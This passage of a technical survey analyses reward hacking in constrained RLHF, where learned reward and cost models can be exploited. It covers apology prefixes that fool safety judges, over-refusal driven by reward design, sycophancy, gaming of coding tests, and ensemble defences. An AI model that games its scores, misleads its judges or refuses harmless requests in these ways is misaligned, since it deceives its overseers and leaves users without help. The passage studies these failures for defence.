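The closed-form policy multiplies the probability of all four by the same factor, so their proportions stay as they were in the reference policy. If the reference policy was three times as likely to produce the effective toxic mixture as the safe advice that works, the trained policy is too. The effect of errors therefore depends on how common they are among the highest-scoring responses, where they can be much more common than among ordinary responses.

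Real training may also favor whichever kind of response is easiest to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the general hypothesis that any scoring model gives some good and bad responses the same score, and that training drifts toward the bad ones when they are easier to produce.

A scoring model can fail to detect harm in nearly every response. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and scored harmlessness with an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier and helpfulness with a word count that reached its maximum at 120 words. The harmlessness score was already 0.999 out of 1 before training, because the classifier detects toxic language, not help with a harmful request. A politely worded 120-word plan for a crime would have scored near the maximum on both. If developers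 used this classifier as a cost model, almost any policy would satisfy the constraint and λ would fall to zero.

Pandit and colleagues found the opposite error in the Safe RLHF cost model, which classed some harmless replies as unsafe. One reply told a novelist to call a locksmith, and another called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and advised against it. Pandit and colleagues argue that the model reacts to keywords more than to meaning. The policy gains nothing from these false alarms, but it can lower its predicted cost by avoiding the keywords that trigger them. They warn that harmful responses without those keywords could pass as safe, which is an error the policy can exploit. Both examples are false alarms, though, so they don't show how often the model misses harm.

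### How λ determines which errors pay

Suppose a stylistic feature changes neither the true reward nor the true cost of a response, but raises its learned reward by u and lowers its learned cost by w. The combined score then rises by u + λw, and the odds of writing the response with the feature instead of without it are multiplied by exp((u + λw)/β). This table gives that factor for three invented features, with β = 1:

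| Feature | Effect on scores | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive formatting | Reward +1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Disclaimer | Cost −1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| Refusal phrasing | Reward −3, cost −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 90 |

The formatting raises the policy's objective by the same amount at every λ. The disclaimer has no effect when λ is zero, but at λ = 5 it raises the objective by far more than formatting or refusal phrasing does. Refusal phrasing makes a response look less helpful, so it raises the objective only when λ is above 2. The same two scoring models can therefore produce a policy that pads its answers at a low λ and one that apologizes constantly at a high λ.

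In Safe RLHF, the effective KL coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2, which makes the change less extreme. As λ goes from 0 to 5, the factor for formatting falls from 7.4 to 1.4, and the factor for the disclaimer rises from 1 to 5.3. Dai and colleagues compared fixed weights by measuring which policies GPT-4 preferred, which doesn't reveal this kind of shift.

The choice of training algorithm can weaken the effect of λ. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight responses have the same learned reward and the same learned cost, except that a disclaimer lowers one response's cost by 1. That response's combined score is higher by λ, but the standard deviation is also proportional to λ, so its rescaled score is √7, or about 2.65, whether λ is 0.01 or 10.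 *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for math problems that no response in the group solves, where a tiny bonus for brevity has as much influence as a large one. Learned rewards rarely tie exactly, so the effect should usually be weaker when the reward is learned.

When λ adapts, missed harm lowers it. In the serial-killer example, suppose the reference policy writes the refusal 50% of the time, the plan 45% of the time, and the same plan with an opening apology 5% of the time. The apology makes the plan no less harmful, but it lowers the learned cost from 2 to −1. With τ = 0, the results are:

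| Cost model | β | λ | Refusal | Plan | Plan with apology | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0.75 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Misled by apology | 1 | 0.62 | 27.6% | 42.5% | 29.9% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Misled by apology | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0 | 2.00 |

In the last row, the policy meets the learned limit exactly but never refuses. Each plan with an apology has a learned cost of −1, so two of them offset one plain plan with a cost of 2. The policy loses much less reward this way than by refusing, because every response still earns the plan's reward of 4.

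### Evidence that apologies mislead safety judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested an apology like this one on 11 language models acting as safety judges. They collected 4,606 responses to 576 safety-related prompts. They then made an altered version of each response by adding an opening that apologized and said the chatbot couldn't respond, leaving the rest unchanged. They asked each judge to pick the safer version or declare a tie, which was always the correct answer.

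Nine of the 11 judges favored the version with the apology. Its win rate minus its loss rate was 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 83 with GPT-4o, and between 39 and 76 with the other seven. Command R Plus almost always correctly rated the two versions as tied, and Command R preferred the version without the apology.

The effect was much smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models, where adding the apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Judges that agreed more with human annotators weren't necessarily harder to mislead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also added false claims of authority, such as an invented source. They expected responses with these claims to look safer, but no judge significantly preferred them, and several rated them as less safe. Researchers therefore can't rely on intuition to predict which features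 will mislead a judge.

These judges were general-purpose models following instructions, not cost models trained on harm labels. A trained cost model could learn the same association if most of the safe responses in its data begin with an apology. The harmlessness models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained had a related bias. They nearly always rated refusals above answers, even when answering was correct.

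### The gold-model method

To measure exploitation, researchers need the true scores of a trained policy's responses. Paying people to label enough of them is expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a gold model instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons and used the rest as a test set.

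The gold model is usually much larger than the models that learn from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the rise and fall of the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let g and h be the fitted constants. The gold score was close to d(g − h·d) for best-of-n sampling and d(g − h·log d) for reinforcement learning. The first formula peaks at d = g/(2h) and the second at d = exp(g/h − 1).

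More comparisons produced better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The method can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller models. Shared errors were a considerable risk here because all the models were versions of GPT-3.

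### Turning points for two scores

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimization with two scores in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned both lines the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

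They first trained policies on each score alone, with five runs per score and no KL penalty. In both cases, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell as the training score kept increasing. They then fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both training scores. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the turning points they had found for each score alone. If a learned reward and cost behave similarly, the level at which a higher r̂ stops being useful depends on how far training has already pushed ĉ.

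In the second stage, Moskovitz and colleagues used these values as targets. Their most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring each score to equal its target. Each score had its own multiplier, which could become negative to push down a score that went too high. A version that only required each score to reach its target did almost as well. Both did better than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned those weights over ten runs. The constrained method's results held up better when training ran three times as long.

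Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. With lower targets, the evaluation score rose faster at first but leveled off sooner, while with higher targets, training pushed both scores beyond the point where they were useful. Targets from the joint surface also worked better than those from separate runs.

This experiment provides only indirect evidence about reward and cost models, because neither score measured harm. The "true" quality was an average of six other text metrics, not a human judgment. Three measured overlap with the human-written line, and three measured the variety and length of the text. Moskovitz and colleagues write in an appendix that they chose the metrics so that Goodhart's law would hold for both scores, so the rise and fall can't show how common overoptimization is. The comparisons between targets are more informative, although they cover one small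 model and one dataset, and finding good targets required access to the evaluation score.

Safe RLHF instead limits the learned cost from above and puts no ceiling on the learned reward, so the policy can pursue overstated rewards indefinitely. Once the average learned cost is below τ, λ falls, which weakens the incentive to lower that cost further. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method of Moskovitz and colleagues to a learned reward model, using a gold model to find the turning point, but doesn't add a cost model.

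### Refusals, invented evidence and templates

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied safety directly. Their models received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters using GRPO and three hand-written rewards:

- The outcome-only reward gave +3 for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it. For a harmless question, it gave +1.5 for an answer and −1.5 for a refusal.
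- The answer-aware reward gave these outcomes less weight and added points for using words from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also gave points for mentioning things in the image, and subtracted points for words that appeared in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents.

A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged the responses. It counted a response as reward hacking if, for example, it refused without good reason, ignored the question or image, or consisted of a stock refusal. On questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky, the rates were:

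| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Yao and colleagues report this combined rate but don't break it down into over-refusal, invented evidence and template answers. The reward formulas still show what training encouraged.

The outcome-only reward encouraged over-refusal. Refusing instead of answering gains 6 points on a risky question and loses 3 on a harmless one, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that the question is risky exceeds one third. In the training set, 234 of the 649 questions (36%) were risky, so a policy that ignored both the image and the question would have scored higher by always refusing (0.12 points on average) than by always answering (−0.12 points). All three rewards also subtracted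 0.01 points per word, which further favored short refusals. Setting λ too high has a similar effect, because it gives avoiding harm more weight than answering harmless questions.

Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to the training and test sets and set the outcome-only reward to +2 for refusing one and +0.5 for answering it. The smallest model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%.

The evidence-aware reward did worse than the answer-aware reward at every model size. A response could earn the evidence-aware reward's extra points by naming objects in the image without using them to answer the question. In a separate test on questions about charts, a large vision-language model checked whether the image supported the response's claims, and adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the different results to the reliability of the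 check, but the two tests also used different tasks.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a related problem. A model could look up safety rules before answering, but it sometimes invented rules and wrote them as if it had retrieved them. Training used separate rewards for safety and for answering sensitive but acceptable questions, and gave any response with invented rules a total reward of zero.

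Yao and colleagues tested template answers with a deliberately extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses, whatever the question. For models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the judge found hacking in 48–53% of responses after training with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The test shows that how much a policy exploits the same flaw can depend on the algorithm, although no developer would use such a reward.

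The researchers also looked at responses that earned a higher reward than the starting model's response to the same question. In several settings, hacking was more common among these than among all responses, which suggests that training created new failures in addition to any inherited from the starting model. The judge came from the same family as the policies, so it could share their weaknesses, and people did not check its decisions at scale. None of the policies was trained on a learned reward minus a learned cost, so the study can't show how errors in the two interact.

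### Other ways of combining helpfulness and safety

Changing how the two scores are combined changes which behavior scores highest. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained policies on a safety classifier alone, which corresponds to an extremely large λ. The larger models became less harmful without a collapse in helpfulness. But the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, refused almost everything, and its helpfulness fell by 34%. This can happen even if the classifier makes no mistakes, because refusals are usually safe.

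The system in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety score for harmful prompts and a helpfulness score for harmless ones. This split balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than a single preference score for every prompt. But on a harmful prompt, an empty refusal can score as high as one that offers a safe alternative.

OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives a completely unsafe response zero reward, however helpful it is. In r̂ − λĉ, by contrast, a large enough reward can offset any finite cost. OpenAI's method also favors safe alternatives over unhelpful refusals, which score low. But a harmful response that the safety model rates as safe can still earn a high reward for helpfulness.

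A policy can also get worse even when its rewards are accurate. Li and colleagues trained models on two rewards, one for solving a math problem and one for writing fewer than 200 tokens. With a Lagrangian method adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model solved only 22% of the test problems in four attempts, compared with 63% when it trained on correctness alone. Its responses averaged nine tokens, too few for much more than a guess. Both rewards scored these responses accurately, but brevity was much easier to achieve than correctness. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the model solved 58% of the problems and its responses were 44% shorter than with correctness alone.

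The total score can hide such a collapse. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The difference between reward and cost can also hide changes. With λ = 1, a response with reward 4 and cost 2 has the same combined score as one with reward 1 and cost −1. Tracking r̂ and ĉ separately would distinguish these two responses, but it wouldn't reveal errors in either score.

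### Why the training models can't detect exploitation

A policy's average learned cost is its average true cost plus the cost model's average error on its responses. If the learned cost falls by 4 points during training, the true cost may have fallen by 4 points, or it may not have changed and the policy may have found responses whose cost the model underestimates by 4 points more than before. The learned scores are the same in both cases. A policy that finds more errors can even look better, because its learned reward rises and its learned cost falls.

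Researchers nevertheless often present such scores as results. Dai and colleagues plotted the reward and cost of their policies' responses using their own reward and cost models, though their human labels are much stronger evidence. Chittepu and colleagues made similar plots with their own trained models and marked a cost of zero as the boundary of harmfulness. These plots can show that training optimized the learned scores, but not that the responses became more helpful or less harmful.

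Testing the policy on new prompts doesn't solve the problem if the same models score the responses. A second cost model can catch some errors, but not the ones it shares with the first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

### An experiment with two gold models

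Researchers could extend the method of Gao and colleagues by using one gold model for reward and another for cost. No one seems to have published this experiment for a policy trained on reward minus cost. The gold models would need a different base model from the learned ones to make shared errors less likely. The gold cost model would also need safe/unsafe labels to make its zero point meaningful.

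The gold models would label pairs of responses from the starting policy, and smaller reward and cost models would learn from those labels. Researchers would then train four policies with the same β and limit τ:

| Reward used in training | Cost used in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Gold | Baseline without scoring errors |
| Learned | Gold | Effect of reward errors |
| Gold | Learned | Effect of cost errors |
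| Learned | Learned | Effect of both together |

At regular intervals during training, all four scoring models would score each policy's responses. Before comparing scores, researchers would have to align each learned model's offset and scale with those of its gold model, using responses from the starting policy. They could then use the gold scores to count how many responses with a high r̂ and a low ĉ fall into each of the four cases. If the fourth policy's gold reward fell or its gold cost rose by more than the second and third policies' changes combined, the two kinds of error would be making each other worse.

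Repeating the experiment with several fixed values of λ would test whether λ determines which errors the policy exploits, as the formula predicts. As λ rises, missed harm should make up a larger share of the exploited errors and overstated reward a smaller share. With an adaptive λ, the policies trained on the learned cost should settle at a learned cost near τ but a gold cost above it.

Researchers could also test specific features without training a policy. They could add apologies and disclaimers to a fixed set of responses and compare the resulting changes in ĉ and the gold cost. A large drop in ĉ with no drop in the gold cost would identify a feature that the policy could exploit.

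People would still have to check some of the results, since the gold models can be wrong too. Checking a random sample of 400 high-scoring responses would estimate a 10% rate of missed harm with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

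## Ensembles of reward and cost models

When the models in an ensemble give a response different scores, at least some of those scores are wrong. Developers can train the policy on a combined score that penalizes the response for this disagreement.

### Building and combining an ensemble

The least compute-intensive way to build an ensemble is to train the same pretrained model several times on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues built theirs this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The seed determines the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They trained every member on all the data, because models trained on less data perform worse. More compute-intensive methods also vary the data, the base model or the pretraining.

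Let r̂_i and ĉ_i be the scores from the i-th reward model and the i-th cost model. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining reward scores. Caution lowers a reward estimate but raises a cost estimate, because cost measures harm.

| Rule | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | mean of r̂_i | mean of ĉ_i |
| Worst case | lowest r̂_i | highest ĉ_i |
| Variance penalty | mean of r̂_i − κ × variance | mean of ĉ_i + κ × variance |

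κ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose four reward models give a response 1 point and a fifth mistakenly gives it 11. The mean is 3, so the policy still gains from the mistake. The worst case is 1. The variance is 16, so with κ = 0.5 the third rule gives 3 − 0.5 × 16 = −5, which is lower than any member's score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead takes the worst case over all rewards that have a given correlation with the learned one, which requires no ensemble.

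Taking the worst case across members makes sense only if their scores share a zero point. Training on comparisons leaves each model's scores with an arbitrary offset for each prompt. If one reward model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', that model will probably set the minimum for every response. An offset doesn't affect how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, because it shifts all their means by the same amount. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the offsets toward zero.

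Safe/unsafe labels help fix a cost model's zero point. Without them, the ensemble's highest cost estimate can be too high even when all the members rank responses identically. If five cost models had independent offsets with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the five estimates would average 1.16 points too high, tightening the constraint by that amount.

### Pessimism about a difference

With both kinds of ensemble, developers can be pessimistic about each score separately or about the combined score. The separate worst case takes the lowest reward and subtracts λ times the highest cost. The joint worst case first computes r̂_i − λĉ_i for each pair of models and then takes the lowest result. With λ = 1 and κ = 0.5, two sets of three pairs give:

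| Rule | (3, 2), (2, 1), (1, 0) | (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences r̂_i − ĉ_i | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, −1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Separate worst case | −1 | −1 |
| Joint worst case | 1 | −1 |
| Separate variance penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Joint variance penalty | 1 | −0.33 |

In the first set, the pairs have different rewards and costs but the same difference. Separate pessimism combines the reward of 1 from the third pair with the cost of 2 from the first, although no pair contains both. In the second set, the third pair does contain both, so the worst single pair and separate pessimism both give −1. The mean is the same whether developers average the scores before or after subtracting.

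The separate worst case is never higher than the joint one, because no pair's difference can be lower than the lowest reward minus λ times the highest cost. This ordering doesn't hold for the variance penalty. The joint penalty includes the covariance between reward and cost scores, which makes it larger than the separate penalty in the second set.

The joint variance penalty also grows faster with λ than the separate penalty does. If the reward and cost scores are uncorrelated and each has variance V, the separate penalty is κV(1 + λ) and the joint penalty is κV(1 + λ²). At λ = 5 these are 6κV and 26κV. Penalizing the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this quadratic growth.

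The pair that gives the joint worst case can depend on λ. In the first set, the pair (1, 0) has the lowest difference when λ is below 1, and the pair (3, 2) has the lowest when λ is above 1. As λ adapts during training, the policy may switch from optimizing the pair with the lowest reward to optimizing the pair with the highest cost.

Joint pessimism about the combined score doesn't make the constraint conservative. All pairs in the first set have the same difference, but their costs range from 0 to 2, and the λ update depends only on cost. Developers who want a conservative constraint also have to update λ with a pessimistic cost.

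Designers who use the highest cost in an ensemble also have to decide whether to take the maximum for each response or after averaging each model's costs over responses. Suppose one cost model scores two responses 0 and 2, while another scores them 2 and 0. Each model's average is 1, so the maximum of the averages is 1. But the highest cost for each response is 2, so the average of the maximums is 2. Taking the maximum for each response is therefore stricter than requiring every model's average cost to meet the limit.

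### When pairing carries information

The two sets in the table contain the same reward scores (3, 2 and 1) and the same cost scores (2, 1 and 0), paired differently. If developers trained every model with its own unrelated seed, the pairing is arbitrary. Renumbering the cost models would then turn the first set into the second and change the joint worst case from 1 to −1 without changing any score.

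When reward and cost models have no meaningful pairing, developers can consider every combination. Three reward models and three cost models give nine differences, and the smallest difference is the lowest reward minus λ times the highest cost. Separate pessimism uses this worst case over all pairings, so it is the natural choice for unrelated models.

Matching each reward model with a particular cost model is informative when the two share a source of variation. For example, developers could train one reward model and one cost model on the same random sample of labeled response pairs, drawn with replacement. If that sample included many comparisons in which annotators overrated long lists of steps, both models would tend to score such lists too high, and the reward minus the cost would change less than either score. Using a different base model for each reward and cost model pair could have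 a similar effect.

Even then, the spread across pairs shows only the errors that vary from pair to pair. A mistake that most annotators make would appear in every sample. A few pairs also give a poor estimate of the correlation between reward and cost errors. With five pairs and no true correlation, the estimate has a standard error of 0.5.

### Early results with five seeds

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models with the gold-model method. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. The learned reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

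The main best-of-n tests used 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the gold score still eventually fell when responses were chosen by the ensemble's mean reward, but not when they were chosen by its worst-case reward or with a variance penalty.

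With PPO and no KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

Disagreement within the ensemble suggests why pessimism helped. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on the mean score, but by only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. Training on the mean had moved the policy toward responses that some members overrated. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member usually added little.

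These experiments favored ensembles in one respect, because the researchers reversed labels at random and so the noise didn't consistently favor any style of response. Human annotators can repeat the same mistake, and every member of the ensemble would then learn it.

### Different pretraining, different errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and tested whether it matters how an ensemble's members come to differ. They pretrained five versions of T5, an open language model from Google, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed, which also determined which part of the pretraining data each one saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version five times, producing 25 reward models of each size.

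All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they differed more on responses that optimization selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to choose the best of 64 summaries, its average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. The chosen summaries averaged 2.63 under reward models with the same pretraining seed, which reproduced 89% of the apparent gain, and 2.35 under those with different pretraining seeds, which reproduced 76%. Much of the error seems to come from the pretrained model's representation of text, which fine-tuning with another seed leaves mostly unchanged.

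The researchers then built ensembles of five. They compared each selected response with one from the starting policy, using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. With 3-billion-parameter members and the mean, the selected responses won this often:

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
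| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the ensembles. With 220-million-parameter reward models, reducing β from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score for summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single model, from −0.46 to −1.31 with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with one that varied the pretraining seed. Both ensembles reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 3-billion-parameter models at β = 0.01, both ensembles scored about 2.36 when their rewards were averaged, compared with 1.73 for a single model. Separate pretraining therefore no longer had an advantage under averaging, but it still had one under the other two combination rules that the researchers tested in reinforcement learning.

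The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. A prompted PaLM 2 model, which wasn't trained on those data, also favored the ensembles, but its judgments showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Their pessimistic rules did slightly better only on summarization with the smaller reward models. This may explain why the results differ. Coste and colleagues used small models and reversed a quarter of the labels, and pessimism should help most when members disagree a lot.

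### Errors that all members share

Some errors appeared in every ensemble member, even when the members were pretrained separately. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of both the summaries and the passages they copied from the original text. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimization greatly exaggerated that preference. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

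Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to classify but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization moves the policy toward those distant responses.

Cost models could have a similar problem if every ensemble member learned to treat apologies as a sign of safety. The members would all assign similarly low costs to a criminal plan that includes an apology, and neither pessimistic rule would penalize it.

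Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal such a shared error. If three cost models all score a plan −1, the plan's true cost could be −1, with no error in any model, or 2, with an error of −3 in each. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. Developers need outside evidence, such as human labels, to tell which is true.

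The proof applies to every combination rule, but shared errors are easiest to quantify for the mean. If k members have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ²[1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

As k grows, the error variance of the ensemble mean approaches σ²ρ rather than zero. With ρ = 0.5, averaging five members leaves 60% of a single member's error variance, and averaging infinitely many leaves 50%. Disagreement measures the part of the error that members don't share. If the members have the same offsets, the expected variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, which shrinks as ρ rises. Low disagreement may therefore mean that the members are accurate or that their errors are nearly identical.

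Afrin and Shihab found that four language-model judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. This estimate may understate the benefit of averaging, because they measured the errors against another learned judge. They show that such a judge's own errors, when independent of the ensemble's, look like an error that every ensemble member shares.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyzes a policy trained on the mean of n reward models from independent runs of the same training procedure. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the models the procedure could produce. The gap shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. If that average model is unbiased, the policy trained on it is the ideal one. Any bias in the average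 model, such as overrating lists, remains in the ensemble however many models it has.

Their bound on the gap also contains a factor that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M = 4, this is about 3,000 at β = 1 and more than 10^35 at β = 0.1. The 1/√n rate therefore gives no useful estimate of how many members a developer would need under strong optimization.

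### Reward ensembles in 2025 and 2026

In most of the more recent experiments, ensembles helped but didn't prevent overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble more diverse than one whose members differ only in their seeds. Four language models from different families, including the model in training, evaluated each solution to a math problem. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Using different model families wasn't enough to prevent exploitation, even though these evaluators hadn't learned from human preferences and so shared no preference data.

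Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used an ensemble mean as a baseline for their own method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), response length, and gaming of coding tests:

| Measure | Before RLHF | One reward model | Ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|---|
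| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 |
| Gaming of tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% |

The ensemble prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy and a third of the increase in gaming. It also lowered the helpfulness score in the sycophancy test from 79.2 to 66.9, still well above the 44.8 before RLHF. The researchers had less reason to tune the ensemble because it competed with their own method. A defense based on disagreement between reward models also did much less than their method against sycophancy and gaming. The researchers attribute this to biases in the training data that the reward models share.

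More elaborate rules for combining scores have shown little advantage over the mean. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. Using the mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the worst case, applying a variance-type penalty, and weighting by error covariance each did so for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. Averaged over all possible groups, five judges did 2.8 percentage points better than one. The test was small, and only 3% of the answers were correct, so it could have missed a modest advantage for one of the rules.

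Whether an ensemble is worthwhile also depends on what else developers could do with the data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected new comparisons from a gold model in each of four rounds, much as Safe RLHF collected human labels in three. Averaging the reward models from all the rounds gave no significant gain over using only the latest one, while training one new model on the comparisons from every round worked better. Ensembles improved considerably when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round they came close to the model trained on all the data. The ensemble members from earlier rounds were trained on an older policy's responses, so they may have been inaccurate on the current policy's responses.

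*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) used very small models to reproduce the benefit that Coste and colleagues reported. Its ensemble was ten sets of decision trees that scored stored numerical representations of the responses. The benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. This fits the variance formula, since averaging can reduce the error from random label noise. Safe RLHF's annotators agreed on only about two thirds of their judgments, so its labels were probably noisy enough for an ensemble to help.

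### Computing cost

Every member has to score every response during training, so scoring time and memory grow in proportion to the ensemble's size. The reward model and cost model in Safe RLHF have about 14 billion parameters in total, which take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Five of each would take up 140 gigabytes. Running the members in parallel saves time but needs more hardware.

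Several methods reduce the compute an ensemble needs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one large network and differ only in small output layers, and others that give each member a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA adapter. In one comparison, the adapters worked better against reward hacking than the output layers. A third approach averages the weights of several trained models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. But the averaged model gives only one score, so it can't show disagreement between the original models. Other methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

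In ensembles that take less compute, the members share more of the network, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they will therefore share more errors. Pretraining each member separately takes the most compute. Starting from several existing base models would avoid that pretraining, but it would create the mismatch with the policy's base model that hurt PPO in *RewardBench 2*. That study didn't test ensembles, so it doesn't show whether the added diversity would make up for the mismatch.

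### Ensembles in constrained RLHF

All of these experiments used ensembles for a single reward. A search of arXiv papers from 2025 onward found no constrained RLHF method that used an ensemble of cost models, but the search was too narrow to rule out such work. Chittepu and colleagues trained one reward model and one cost model, and Pandit and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as doing the same. The successors to Safe RLHF listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* change the constraint or the training algorithm.

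In the Gaussian example of a noisy cost model, with β = 1 and τ = 0, averaging several cost models that each have an error variance of 1 reduces the variance to v, given by the formula above. The multiplier then settles at 2/(1 + v) and the true cost at 2v/(1 + v).

| Cost models | Correlation of errors | v | λ | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
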